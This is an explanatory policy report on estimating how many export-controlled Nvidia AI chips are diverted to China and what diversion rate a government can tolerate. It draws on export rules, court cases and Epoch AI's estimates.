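# Estimating the Diversion of AI Chips under Export Controls and Deciding What Rate Is Tolerable

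## AI chips, export rules and how chips reach unauthorised users

The diversion of AI chips is the physical movement of export-controlled processors to users or places that the export rules forbid. The main case is the flow of chips from the American company Nvidia into China, where United States law has restricted their sale since October 2022. Nobody has a count of the diverted chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. A government that allows exports under safeguards has to judge what share of the chips will end up with unauthorised users, and how large a share it can accept. Both judgements start from how chips reach a data centre and what the law allows along the way.

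### From chip to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games. Drawing a scene and running a neural network both require huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions, most of which a chip can do at the same time, so the same kind of hardware suits both. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's H100, its successor the H200, and the newer Blackwell series, which includes the B200. Grunewald and Fist put Nvidia's market share at an estimated 80 to 95 percent, and all the evidence of smuggling they had found by mid-2025 concerned Nvidia chips.

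A bare chip is of little use to a data centre. Server makers combine several chips, typically eight, with ordinary processors, memory and networking in one machine. Some of the most advanced machines are about the size of a refrigerator and weigh several thousand pounds (GZERO Media, 2026). Chips also travel singly, as cards or modules that someone can build into a server later. Chinese retailers have advertised servers from Chinese makers with banned Nvidia chips inside, which suggests to Grunewald and Fist that some chips enter the country as cards or modules. Analysts can add seizures of servers to seizures of cards only after converting both to numbers of chips.

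Nvidia designs its chips and contracts out their manufacture, mainly to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell then build machines containing the chips. A large cloud provider or AI laboratory may buy directly from the server maker, often after a three-way negotiation that includes Nvidia. Smaller buyers tend to buy through a distributor and one or more resellers. With each extra sale, the companies at the top of the chain know less about who holds the machine. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled, and pointed to the "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

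### Why the United States restricts the chips, and since when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls on AI chips. Its original reasons for them were military and political. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes China's use of advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous military systems, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track and surveil its citizens. By 2026 the bureau's list of dangers also included cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. The controls also keep American AI laboratories ahead of Chinese ones, which many supporters see as a further purpose.

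The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, and nothing in the hardware tells an official which it will be. The rules therefore sort chips by performance, and buyers mainly by where they are and where their parent company has its headquarters. The main steps were these:

- **October 2022:** BIS required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, to China, and announced that it would presume against granting most applications.
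- **October 2023:** BIS replaced its test of how fast chips exchange data with one of computing power per unit of chip area, which caught the A800 and H800 that Nvidia had made to comply with the first rule, and it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop chips reaching China through intermediaries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* summarises.
- **April 2025:** The government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export to China the H20, a weaker chip that it had been selling there lawfully, as Nvidia (2025) reported to its investors.
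- **January 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200, and of comparable or weaker chips, to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **November 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

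Older writing on the subject also refers to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

### Lawful sale, diversion and remote access

Some Nvidia chips in use in China were imported legally, and an estimate of diversion has to exclude them. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Chinese buyers could import legally until October 2023. H20s went to China in large numbers until April 2025, and since January 2026 exporters have been allowed to ship H200s there under licence.

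Outside China, it is harder to tell which sales are lawful. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to send chips anywhere to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau (The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). The second requirement dates from late 2023 and caused enough confusion that BIS restated it in guidance of 31 May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). Malaysia was not among the 40 or so countries, so a Malaysian firm with Malaysian owners could buy H100s without a licence, and the sale was lawful if the firm installed and used them.

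Diversion begins when such a firm ships the chips on to China. The American rules cover re-export from one foreign country to another as well as transfers within a country. If the Malaysian firm hands its servers to a Chinese company's local subsidiary without a licence, it breaks the rules even though the servers never leave Malaysia. This is also diversion, because the chips have gone to an unauthorised user.

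Remote access means using chips in another country over a network. Until November 2026 it was largely legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A data centre in Johor, Malaysia, could comply fully with the rules while serving a customer in Shenzhen.

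The new rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that the chips will go to a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, that provides companies from the embargoed countries or Macau with more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. The rule also applies to chips already installed if a data centre later starts to rent them out in this way, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that operators who were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as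 those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

BIS's power to do this is open to dispute. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority.

Unlicensed rental above the threshold is now an offence, but it is still not diversion, because the chips stay at their documented location. For example, a White House adviser said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot AI had accessed high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, which appears to be remote access. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had developed a model with thousands of chips that had been taken out of machines abroad and brought into China, which would be diversion. Evidence that a Chinese laboratory trained a model on Nvidia hardware is consistent with either, so it is weak evidence of diversion unless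 the hardware's location is known.

### The two main routes

Chinese buyers want chips they cannot lawfully get, which creates an incentive to divert them. Grunewald and Fist estimate that in mid-2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training AI models as the best chip that exporters could legally send to China, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese one. The H200 rule has since narrowed the gap between banned and legally exportable chips for buyers who obtain a licensed supply. Chinese vendors face no bar on selling chips that are already in the country, and public records show that universities and research institutes there have bought restricted Nvidia chips.

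Most diverted chips probably pass through a third country, generally in East or Southeast Asia. In CNAS's online summary of the paper (2025), Grunewald and Fist identify the two large-scale routes they consider most likely.

On one route, many front companies each buy fairly small lots. A front company is a firm that buys chips in its own name for a hidden end user who is not allowed to have them. It may have no other business and costs little to set up. These firms buy from resellers, several steps away from Nvidia, and send on everything they receive.

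The other route is through a few cloud companies that run real data centres for real customers. Their legitimate business makes large orders plausible, so they can buy directly from server makers or Nvidia. They keep some of the machines and re-export the rest. Allegations against Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, resemble this pattern. GZERO Media reports that it joined Nvidia's programme for cloud partners in 2023 and that servers it acquired allegedly ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and Washington later put it on a trade blacklist. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has maintained that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips.

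The division simplifies modelling, but actual cases can have features of both routes. The Information described a company in eastern China that ordered around 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The buyer of record was a shell company, as on the first route, but the order was as large as those on the second, and the chips spent some weeks in rented data-centre space before they left for China. The distinction is still useful to an estimator. Overlooking a few small buyers among hundreds changes the total very little, but missing one of a handful of large buyers, or misjudging the fraction of chips it sends on, can make the whole estimate badly wrong.

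### What a security regime consists of

A security regime is the set of rules, checks and technical safeguards under which a batch of chips is exported. Regimes vary. A sale to a Malaysian company in 2024 might involve little more than the seller's own checks on the customer, while an H200 shipment to China in 2026 is subject to many conditions.

Exporters apply for any licence the law requires, and BIS decides together with other government agencies. The H200 rule gives a fair idea of what an application contains. The exporter must state the chip's performance, show that the sale will not delay supply to American customers, and list the remote users that the buyer will serve in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. This limit is an exposure cap, which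 bounds the loss even if every exported chip is diverted.

The buyer supplies the end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the machines, where and for what. Nvidia asks buyers of its high-end servers for such statements whether or not the sale needs a licence.

Private companies are responsible for most customer screening. BIS relies on exporters to identify their customers, notice warning signs and report violations, and server makers and distributors are supposed to do the same for their own buyers. Grunewald and Fist argue that these companies have limited reason to investigate thoroughly, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. Data centres screen the customers who rent from them. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires exporters to keep records of a data centre's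 checks on who owns its customers and, if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, to resolve that before shipping.

Nvidia, Supermicro and BIS all inspect installed machines. The two companies often send their own local sales staff, whose pay depends on selling more. BIS has export control officers abroad, but Grunewald and Fist counted only six across East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In China, Chinese law and a US-China agreement restrict what BIS can investigate.

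Technical checks, the newest part of the controls, cover both what is exported and where it ends up. Under the H200 rule, an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. This test does not check where the chips go after export. Location verification is meant to do that. In Grunewald and Fist's proposal, the chip designer would add software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China, and BIS would make periodic proof a condition of the export licence.

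## Defining the diversion rate

A diversion rate is the number of diverted chips divided by a stated total over a stated period. Analysts who agree on the facts about the trade can still report rates that differ by a factor of ten, because they may count chips at different stages, in different units and against different totals.

### Which chips count as diverted

An analyst can count a chip as diverted when a front company orders it, when someone ships it on, or when it arrives, and the totals can differ widely. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* reports that prosecutors in Taiwan allege a network sent 74 servers containing Nvidia chips to China and tried to send another 56, which the Coast Guard seized in May 2026. The total is 130 servers if the analyst counts orders, but 74 if only arrivals count. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in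 which, prosecutors said, 400 A100s reached China, while law enforcement stopped two other shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The stopped shipments held the newer chips, so the choice of stage also affects which models are counted.

The largest case so far concerns people linked to Supermicro. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three of them over servers worth about $2.5 billion that went to a company in Southeast Asia. The indictment gives the value of the servers that reached China only for April and May 2025, when it alleges that $510 million worth arrived. News reports tend to use the larger number, but a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee describes the case as a conspiracy to export about $510 million in servers. Neither number is a good estimate of the total that reached China, because prosecutors also allege that most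 of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction went on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from a research group that tracks AI hardware, therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth was diverted to China.

Missing chips are harder to classify. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China or elsewhere, and Epoch AI allows for any number from zero to 50,000 having gone to China.

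Orders by front companies are a better measure of how often customer screening fails, since the seller has already approved the wrong buyer by that point, but arrivals are a better measure of what the forbidden users gained. Epoch AI counts only chips that arrive in China, so its total leaves out unlicensed transfers to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which are also diversion.

### Chips, computing power, dollars or megawatts

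The simplest unit is the chip, but a 2025 chip is far more powerful than a 2020 chip. Analysts often convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of one Nvidia H100. A B200 is about 2.5 H100e and an A100 about 0.3. The choice of unit can change the apparent trend. Epoch AI's median estimates for diversion to China rise by about two thirds when measured in chips, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Measured in computing power, they triple from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e, because smugglers had moved to the Blackwell series.

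H100e measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet it is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

Dollar figures are easy to get from indictments and customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison of customs records in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling. To convert it into a number of chips, an analyst has to assume what was in the servers and what price the importers declared for them. Resale prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

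Power figures are even harder to convert. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, but it has not published a breakdown by model. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* calculates that this would be 2.14 million chips if all were H200s, rated at 700 watts, or 1.5 million if all were B200s, rated at 1,000 watts. The B200s would provide more computing power despite their smaller number, about 3.8 million H100e compared with 2.1 million for the H200s. Both calculations assume that the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so the chip counts and H100e totals would halve if SemiAnalysis meant data-centre power.

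### Dividing by the right total

The diversion rate depends heavily on the denominator. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were diverted to China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The AI chips sold worldwide by then had a total computing power of about 20 million H100e, so the median estimate is about 3 percent of global sales. It is also about a third of China's total of nearly 1.9 million H100e, which includes roughly 1.2 million from lawful imports and domestic production.

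Some useful totals fall in between. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies own just over 5 percent through recorded purchases, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). None of the five American companies appears as an alleged diverter in Epoch AI's list of cases. If all the diverted chips came from sales to everyone else, the relevant total is about 5 million H100e and the diversion rate is about 13 percent.

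| Total | Size in H100e | Diverted share (median) | Diverted share (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold worldwide | 20 million | 3% | 1.5–8% |
| Chips sold to buyers other than the five US giants and recorded Chinese customers | about 5 million | 13% | 6–32% |
| All AI chips in China, including diverted ones | about 1.9 million | 35% | 19–57% |

The interval in the table reflects only the uncertainty about how many chips were diverted. The 13 percent is a rough calculation, and its denominator still includes purchases by large American buyers such as xAI and CoreWeave, which are unlikely sources of smuggled chips. The rate among small resellers in Southeast Asia could be much higher.

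These are all cumulative figures, or stocks, whereas a yearly rate divides one year's diversion by the same year's sales. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If annual sales grew at that pace and earlier sales were small, about 14 million of the 20 million H100e were sold in 2025 and a little under 6 million in 2024. Epoch AI's yearly medians then imply a diversion rate of about 3 percent in both years, even though the amount diverted tripled.

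Judging current safeguards requires the yearly figure, because the stock includes chips sold under rules that BIS has since replaced. The stock is needed to judge what China can do with its chips. Ideally it would exclude chips that have worn out, but public estimates generally include them.

### Nvidia's half of one percent

In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 Nvidia B300 chips on the network of the state-owned China Telecom. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, replied that diversion amounted to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". The spokesperson added that tens of millions of GPUs were in service in approved countries.

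Nvidia did not show its calculation. Presumably it divided the number of chips named in court cases by those tens of millions, which would make the figure plausible. Epoch AI's list of public allegations through 2025 totals about 157,000 chips. Without the 50,000 that may be missing from Megaspeed, which the authorities are still investigating, the total is about 107,000, or 0.36 percent of 30 million.

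But this rate includes only known diversion, not smuggling that nobody has discovered. C4ADS (2026), a report from a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips explicitly mentioned in six months of government records and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. Epoch AI's median estimate for all diversion to China, known and unknown, is 466,000 chips, or about 1.6 percent of 30 million.

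The denominator also makes the rate look lower. Most of the chips in it went to buyers who were unlikely to smuggle them, and "GPUs" may cover old or weak models that few smugglers want. Measured in computing power, the known cases alone come to 282,000 H100e, or 1.4 percent of the world total. That total includes nearly 4 million H100e of Google's own chips, which Nvidia did not make.

In the same statement, Nvidia called diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has at home. This claim uses a different denominator, and ChinaTalk's estimates contradict it. They put smuggled chips at 452,000 H100e, half the 904,000 H100e of chips made by Chinese companies.

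The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. This was before his Senate testimony of December 2026.

### The rate under one security regime

A government deciding whether to allow a batch of exports needs to know how many of *those* chips will go astray. The regime-specific diversion rate is:

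**chips sold under the regime that reach unauthorised users ÷ all chips sold under the regime**

A worldwide average is a poor substitute because it combines sales to Microsoft with sales to a little-known reseller. The average can fall simply because Microsoft buys more chips, even if the safeguards on the reseller don't improve.

Public data rarely give the regime-specific rate. Case documents usually describe the chips and their value but give less detail about the checks behind each original sale. Total sales under each regime are also missing. Epoch AI notes that chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customers, who may be server assemblers, so their accounts do not show how many chips went to, say, Malaysian buyers without a licence. Nvidia itself may not know, as the New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times found that the company had relatively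 few internal checks for vetting customers and tracking sales, and that about three dozen of its 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance. A buyer can also install servers this year and ship them on next year, so the diversion rate for the most recent sales will always look lower than it is.

For lawful sales of the H200 to China, public figures put an upper limit on the denominator. American chipmakers received approval to sell about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X, according to congressional records cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Approved chips have not necessarily shipped, so the denominator may be smaller. The numerator is unknown because BIS can investigate little inside China and has no good way to learn how many H200s pass from an approved buyer to a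 forbidden one.

The literature on the H200 rule uses "diversion" in a second sense. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), defines it as a sale to China that takes stock or manufacturing capacity from American customers. The report estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for the United States. In this sense, a licensed H200 held by its approved user can count as diversion, so such figures do not belong in a smuggling rate.

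Even a well-measured rate can mislead if exports are growing. Suppose a regime covers a million chips a year and 3 percent of them, or 30,000 chips, are diverted. If exports under it grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, as Epoch AI finds computing power worldwide does, 3 percent will be about 190,000 chips two years later. To hold the number at 30,000, the government would have to bring the rate below half a percent.

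### What the rate leaves out

None of these rates includes remote access, which may give Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling does. ChinaTalk estimates that they can remotely access about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, which is more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. It set ranges for known projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and added a multiplier for undiscovered ones. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, or nearly 40,000 H100e. In Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, only Supermicro and Megaspeed are larger.

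These numbers are uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure is what journalists and company documents have reported, and the upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies could be renting out after meeting the needs of American AI labs. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower end, which would still be about 50% higher than ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips.

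By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips provide a quarter of the computing power inside China but only 16 percent of what Chinese companies can use when remote access is included. Smuggled and rented chips together provide just over half of that larger total. A government that looked only at the diversion rate could therefore conclude that its controls were working while Chinese companies got most of their restricted computing power by renting it. Remote access is easier to stop, though, because a government can order a cloud company to cut off a customer but cannot recall a smuggled server from China.

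The two routes are also likely to affect each other. Estimates of diversion through 2025 predate the November 2026 rule that restricted remote access. If some customers that the rule shuts out turn to smugglers, a rate measured in 2025 will be too low for 2027.

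## Estimating diversion from known cases

Estimating a diversion rate requires a count of diverted chips. The most direct way to get one is to add up the known cases and adjust for the undetected ones. Epoch AI did this for 2024 and 2025 in its April 2026 report. It listed the cases, converted each to H100e, discounted for false allegations and for shipments that never arrived, and divided the result by the detection rate, which is the share of all diverted chips that has been detected.

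**estimated diversion = known H100e × share that really arrived ÷ detection rate**

Anyone can check each known case against documents. The detection rate is closer to a guess, and it affects the estimate more than any other term in the formula.

### Listing the cases and converting them

Epoch AI's list has twelve entries, drawn from indictments and news investigations, that total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 percent of the computing power, while the smallest entry is a college student with six A100s. Five of the smaller entries, totaling about 9,300 chips, come from journalists' accounts of individual sellers and brokers.

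Anyone compiling such a list has to check that no two entries cover the same chips. US prosecutors refer to the firm that bought Supermicro's servers only as "Company-1". Epoch AI judged that it was not Megaspeed, because reporting suggested that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and the server maker Aivres. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* has since identified the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok, so the Supermicro and Megaspeed entries seem to be separate.

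Prosecutors usually state a value in dollars, so the analyst must assume a price and a mix of chip models. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case into about 80,000 chips, at roughly $31,000 each, and assumes that half were B200s. That comes to about 140,000 H100e, counting each B200 as 2.5 H100e and each H100 or H200 as one.

A later case suggests the assumed price is a little low. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) mentions a purchase order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 per chip with eight chips per server. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy only 71,000 chips, or fewer if half were the more expensive B200s. Correcting for this might lower the final estimate by 5 to 15 percent, which is small compared with the uncertainties in the later steps.

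### What prosecutors have alleged and what they have proved

Of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China, all within a few weeks (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Their evidence for the rest is indirect. They say that Company-1 could not have stored or used what it was buying.

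EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Supermicro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already left for China. At eight chips per server, this partial count would come to about 17,000 chips, or about a fifth of Epoch AI's 80,000.

The broker Ting-Wei Sun, one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The plea covers four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as 2 November 2026, but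 by December EconoTimes was reporting that the next court date was 3 May 2027. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is still at large, and Supermicro itself is not a defendant. Sun's plea makes it much harder to doubt that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China, because prosecutors do not have to prove a total for a conspiracy charge.

The case of Hao Global, a Texas company, is smaller but better established, because the company and its owner pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* puts the value of the H100s and H200s at $160 million or more, but that covers chips they "exported and attempted to export". The US attorney said that law enforcement stopped about $100 million worth from going overseas, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling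 $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). That leaves about $60 million. Epoch AI records 1,776 chips, the number it believes reached China, based on the plea deal. This works out to about $34,000 per chip, a plausible price, so the two sources agree well. Using the full $160 million would overstate the diversion almost threefold.

Some cases should add little or nothing to the estimate. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a Florida case with two completed exports and two shipments that law enforcement stopped. Epoch AI counts only the 400 A100s from the completed exports, or 126 H100e. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes three people who allegedly ordered 750 servers in October 2023, 600 of them with controlled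 chips, and another 500 in April 2024, all in the names of Thai companies. Neither sale went through, so these orders should count as zero, although at eight chips per server they would have added about 8,800 controlled chips to the list, nearly five times the Hao Global entry.

Two prosecutions came too late for Epoch AI's count:

- **Taiwan's B300 case.** The 74 servers, out of 130, that allegedly reached China would hold about 590 chips, or some 1,500 H100e if a B300 counts the same as a B200. The prosecutors in Keelung brought charges in August 2026. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, a Taiwanese news report, covers a preparatory hearing in November at which one defendant denied any crime. The charges are breach of trust and forgery.
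- **The Earthmade case.** Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse Lui of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers containing A100s and H100s. If all were H100 servers at the price in the purchase order, that is about 8,500 chips. No court has yet tested the allegation.

Together they would add about 10,000 H100e, or 3 to 4 percent, to the list's total, though some of the Taiwanese servers may have moved in 2026, which is outside the period Epoch AI covers. Very little of the total comes from cases that ended in a conviction. The Hao Global case, with 1,776 chips, accounts for 0.6 percent.

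### Discounting for false and failed diversion

Epoch AI discounts the list twice. For the two largest cases it uses ranges, from half to all of the servers for Supermicro and from none to all of the missing chips for Megaspeed. It then assumes that reporting in general is about 80 percent accurate, with a 90% interval of 61 to 94 percent. Taking the middle of each range, the sum is short enough to do by hand:

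| Cases | Alleged H100e | Share counted | H100e left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 75% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,000 |
| The other ten | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| All cases | 282,000 | | 191,000 |
| After 80% reporting accuracy | | | 153,000 |

Epoch AI assumes the 80 percent rather than deriving it from past cases. Applying it probably discounts the Hao Global entry too much, because that number comes from a plea deal, but the entry is too small to matter.

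The final estimate depends heavily on the judgements about the two big cases. A strict reader might count only the $510 million that prosecutors explicitly say reached China from Supermicro, which would lower the remainder from 153,000 to about 91,000 H100e and the final estimate by the same 40 percent. With Supermicro kept at three quarters, the remainder is 109,000 H100e if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and 198,000 if all of them did.

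### Dividing by the detection rate

If 80 percent of diverted chips have been detected, the 153,000 known H100e imply a total of about 190,000. A detection rate of 25 percent gives 610,000, and 10 percent gives 1.5 million.

Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution. The median is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. (The 660,000 estimate in the previous section also uses evidence from resellers in China.) The ends of the interval are close to the hand-calculated values because uncertainty about the detection rate accounts for most of the spread.

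The medians are further apart, and an inconsistency in Epoch AI's report may be the reason. The main text gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives it as 10 to 60 percent. This changes little at the top of the range, where a rate of 60 percent implies a total of 255,000 instead of 190,000, but it does affect the median. If the model draws the rate from a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that could be several times too high or too low, the median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. For 10 and 60 percent that is 24.5 percent, the same as the median in the note. For 10 and 80 percent it is 28 percent, and dividing 153,000 by 0.28 gives about 540,000, very close to the published result. The published median therefore seems to come from the wider interval, though a different treatment of Megaspeed's chips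 could have the same effect.

### Where the 25 percent comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chip diversion. Epoch AI inferred one from other offences, citing detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It considers these better guides than drug smuggling because chip diversion also involves financial fraud. It also points out that detection is easier than interception. Police who seize a drug shipment learn little about earlier ones, but investigators who identify a fraudulent chip buyer can go back through years of invoices. A single case like Supermicro's can therefore add $2.5 billion to the list.

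The comparison has weaknesses. A tax authority has a return from most of the people it might audit, and it can demand their records. A company that falsifies its accounts has auditors, employees and shareholders who may notice. Diverted chips end up in a country where American investigators have little access and where selling them is legal. It is also unclear whether a detection rate for tax evasion or fraud applies to chips. If the rate is the share of *offenders* caught, and large offenders are caught more often, the share of *chips* detected would be higher.

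Other estimates of the total allow a rough check on the detection rate. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is equivalent to 2.1 million to 3.8 million H100e, so the 153,000 known H100e would be 4 to 7 percent of the total. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres, the total would be half as large and the detection rate would be 8 to 15 percent. These rates are at or below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. But SemiAnalysis's figure dates from November 2026 and presumably includes chips that arrived that year, so the rate for 2024 and 2025 would be somewhat higher. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis also says that the Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion about the scale.

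Epoch AI found a $3 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records, which suggests a higher diversion rate on one route. About $1.7 billion worth of Megaspeed's chips were missing in a count at its Malaysian data centres. Half of them would account for a little over a quarter of the gap, which is consistent with a 25 percent rate, but the half is an assumption. All of them would account for over 50 percent.

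None of this pins the rate down. Anyone who had a reliable independent total would not need the detection rate at all.

### Which cases come to light

The known cases are probably not a fair sample of all diversion, so a single detection rate is unlikely to fit them all. Large schemes involve more staff, paperwork and money, so they are presumably easier to find. If so, they are overrepresented among the known cases. Suppose investigators and journalists find half of the volume in schemes as large as Supermicro's and Megaspeed's but only a tenth of the rest. After the 80 percent adjustment, the two big cases contribute 129,000 H100e to the known total and the others 24,000. Dividing each by its own rate gives about 260,000 and 240,000, or 500,000 altogether. If the rates were 25 and 5 percent, the total would be about a million. Small operators would account for nearly half of the total in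 both cases. These rates are invented, but they show that there could be a great deal of small-scale smuggling even though hardly any small cases are known.

The estimate is also unstable because there are so few large cases. Before prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment in March 2026, the same calculation with a 25 percent detection rate would have given about 270,000 H100e. The indictment more than doubled that figure, although the number of smuggled chips had not changed. A greater concern is that another scheme of that size could be running undiscovered without raising the estimate.

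Most of the prosecutions are American, and the Justice Department can most easily reach people who live in the United States or buy from suppliers there. It has charged business owners in Texas, Florida and California. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* concerns two more California residents. Epoch AI attributes about 1,600 chips to their company, ALX Solutions. A scheme that runs entirely through Asian resellers may surface only if a local government investigates, which can depend on luck. Taiwanese authorities, for example, found the B300 network while investigating drug smuggling.

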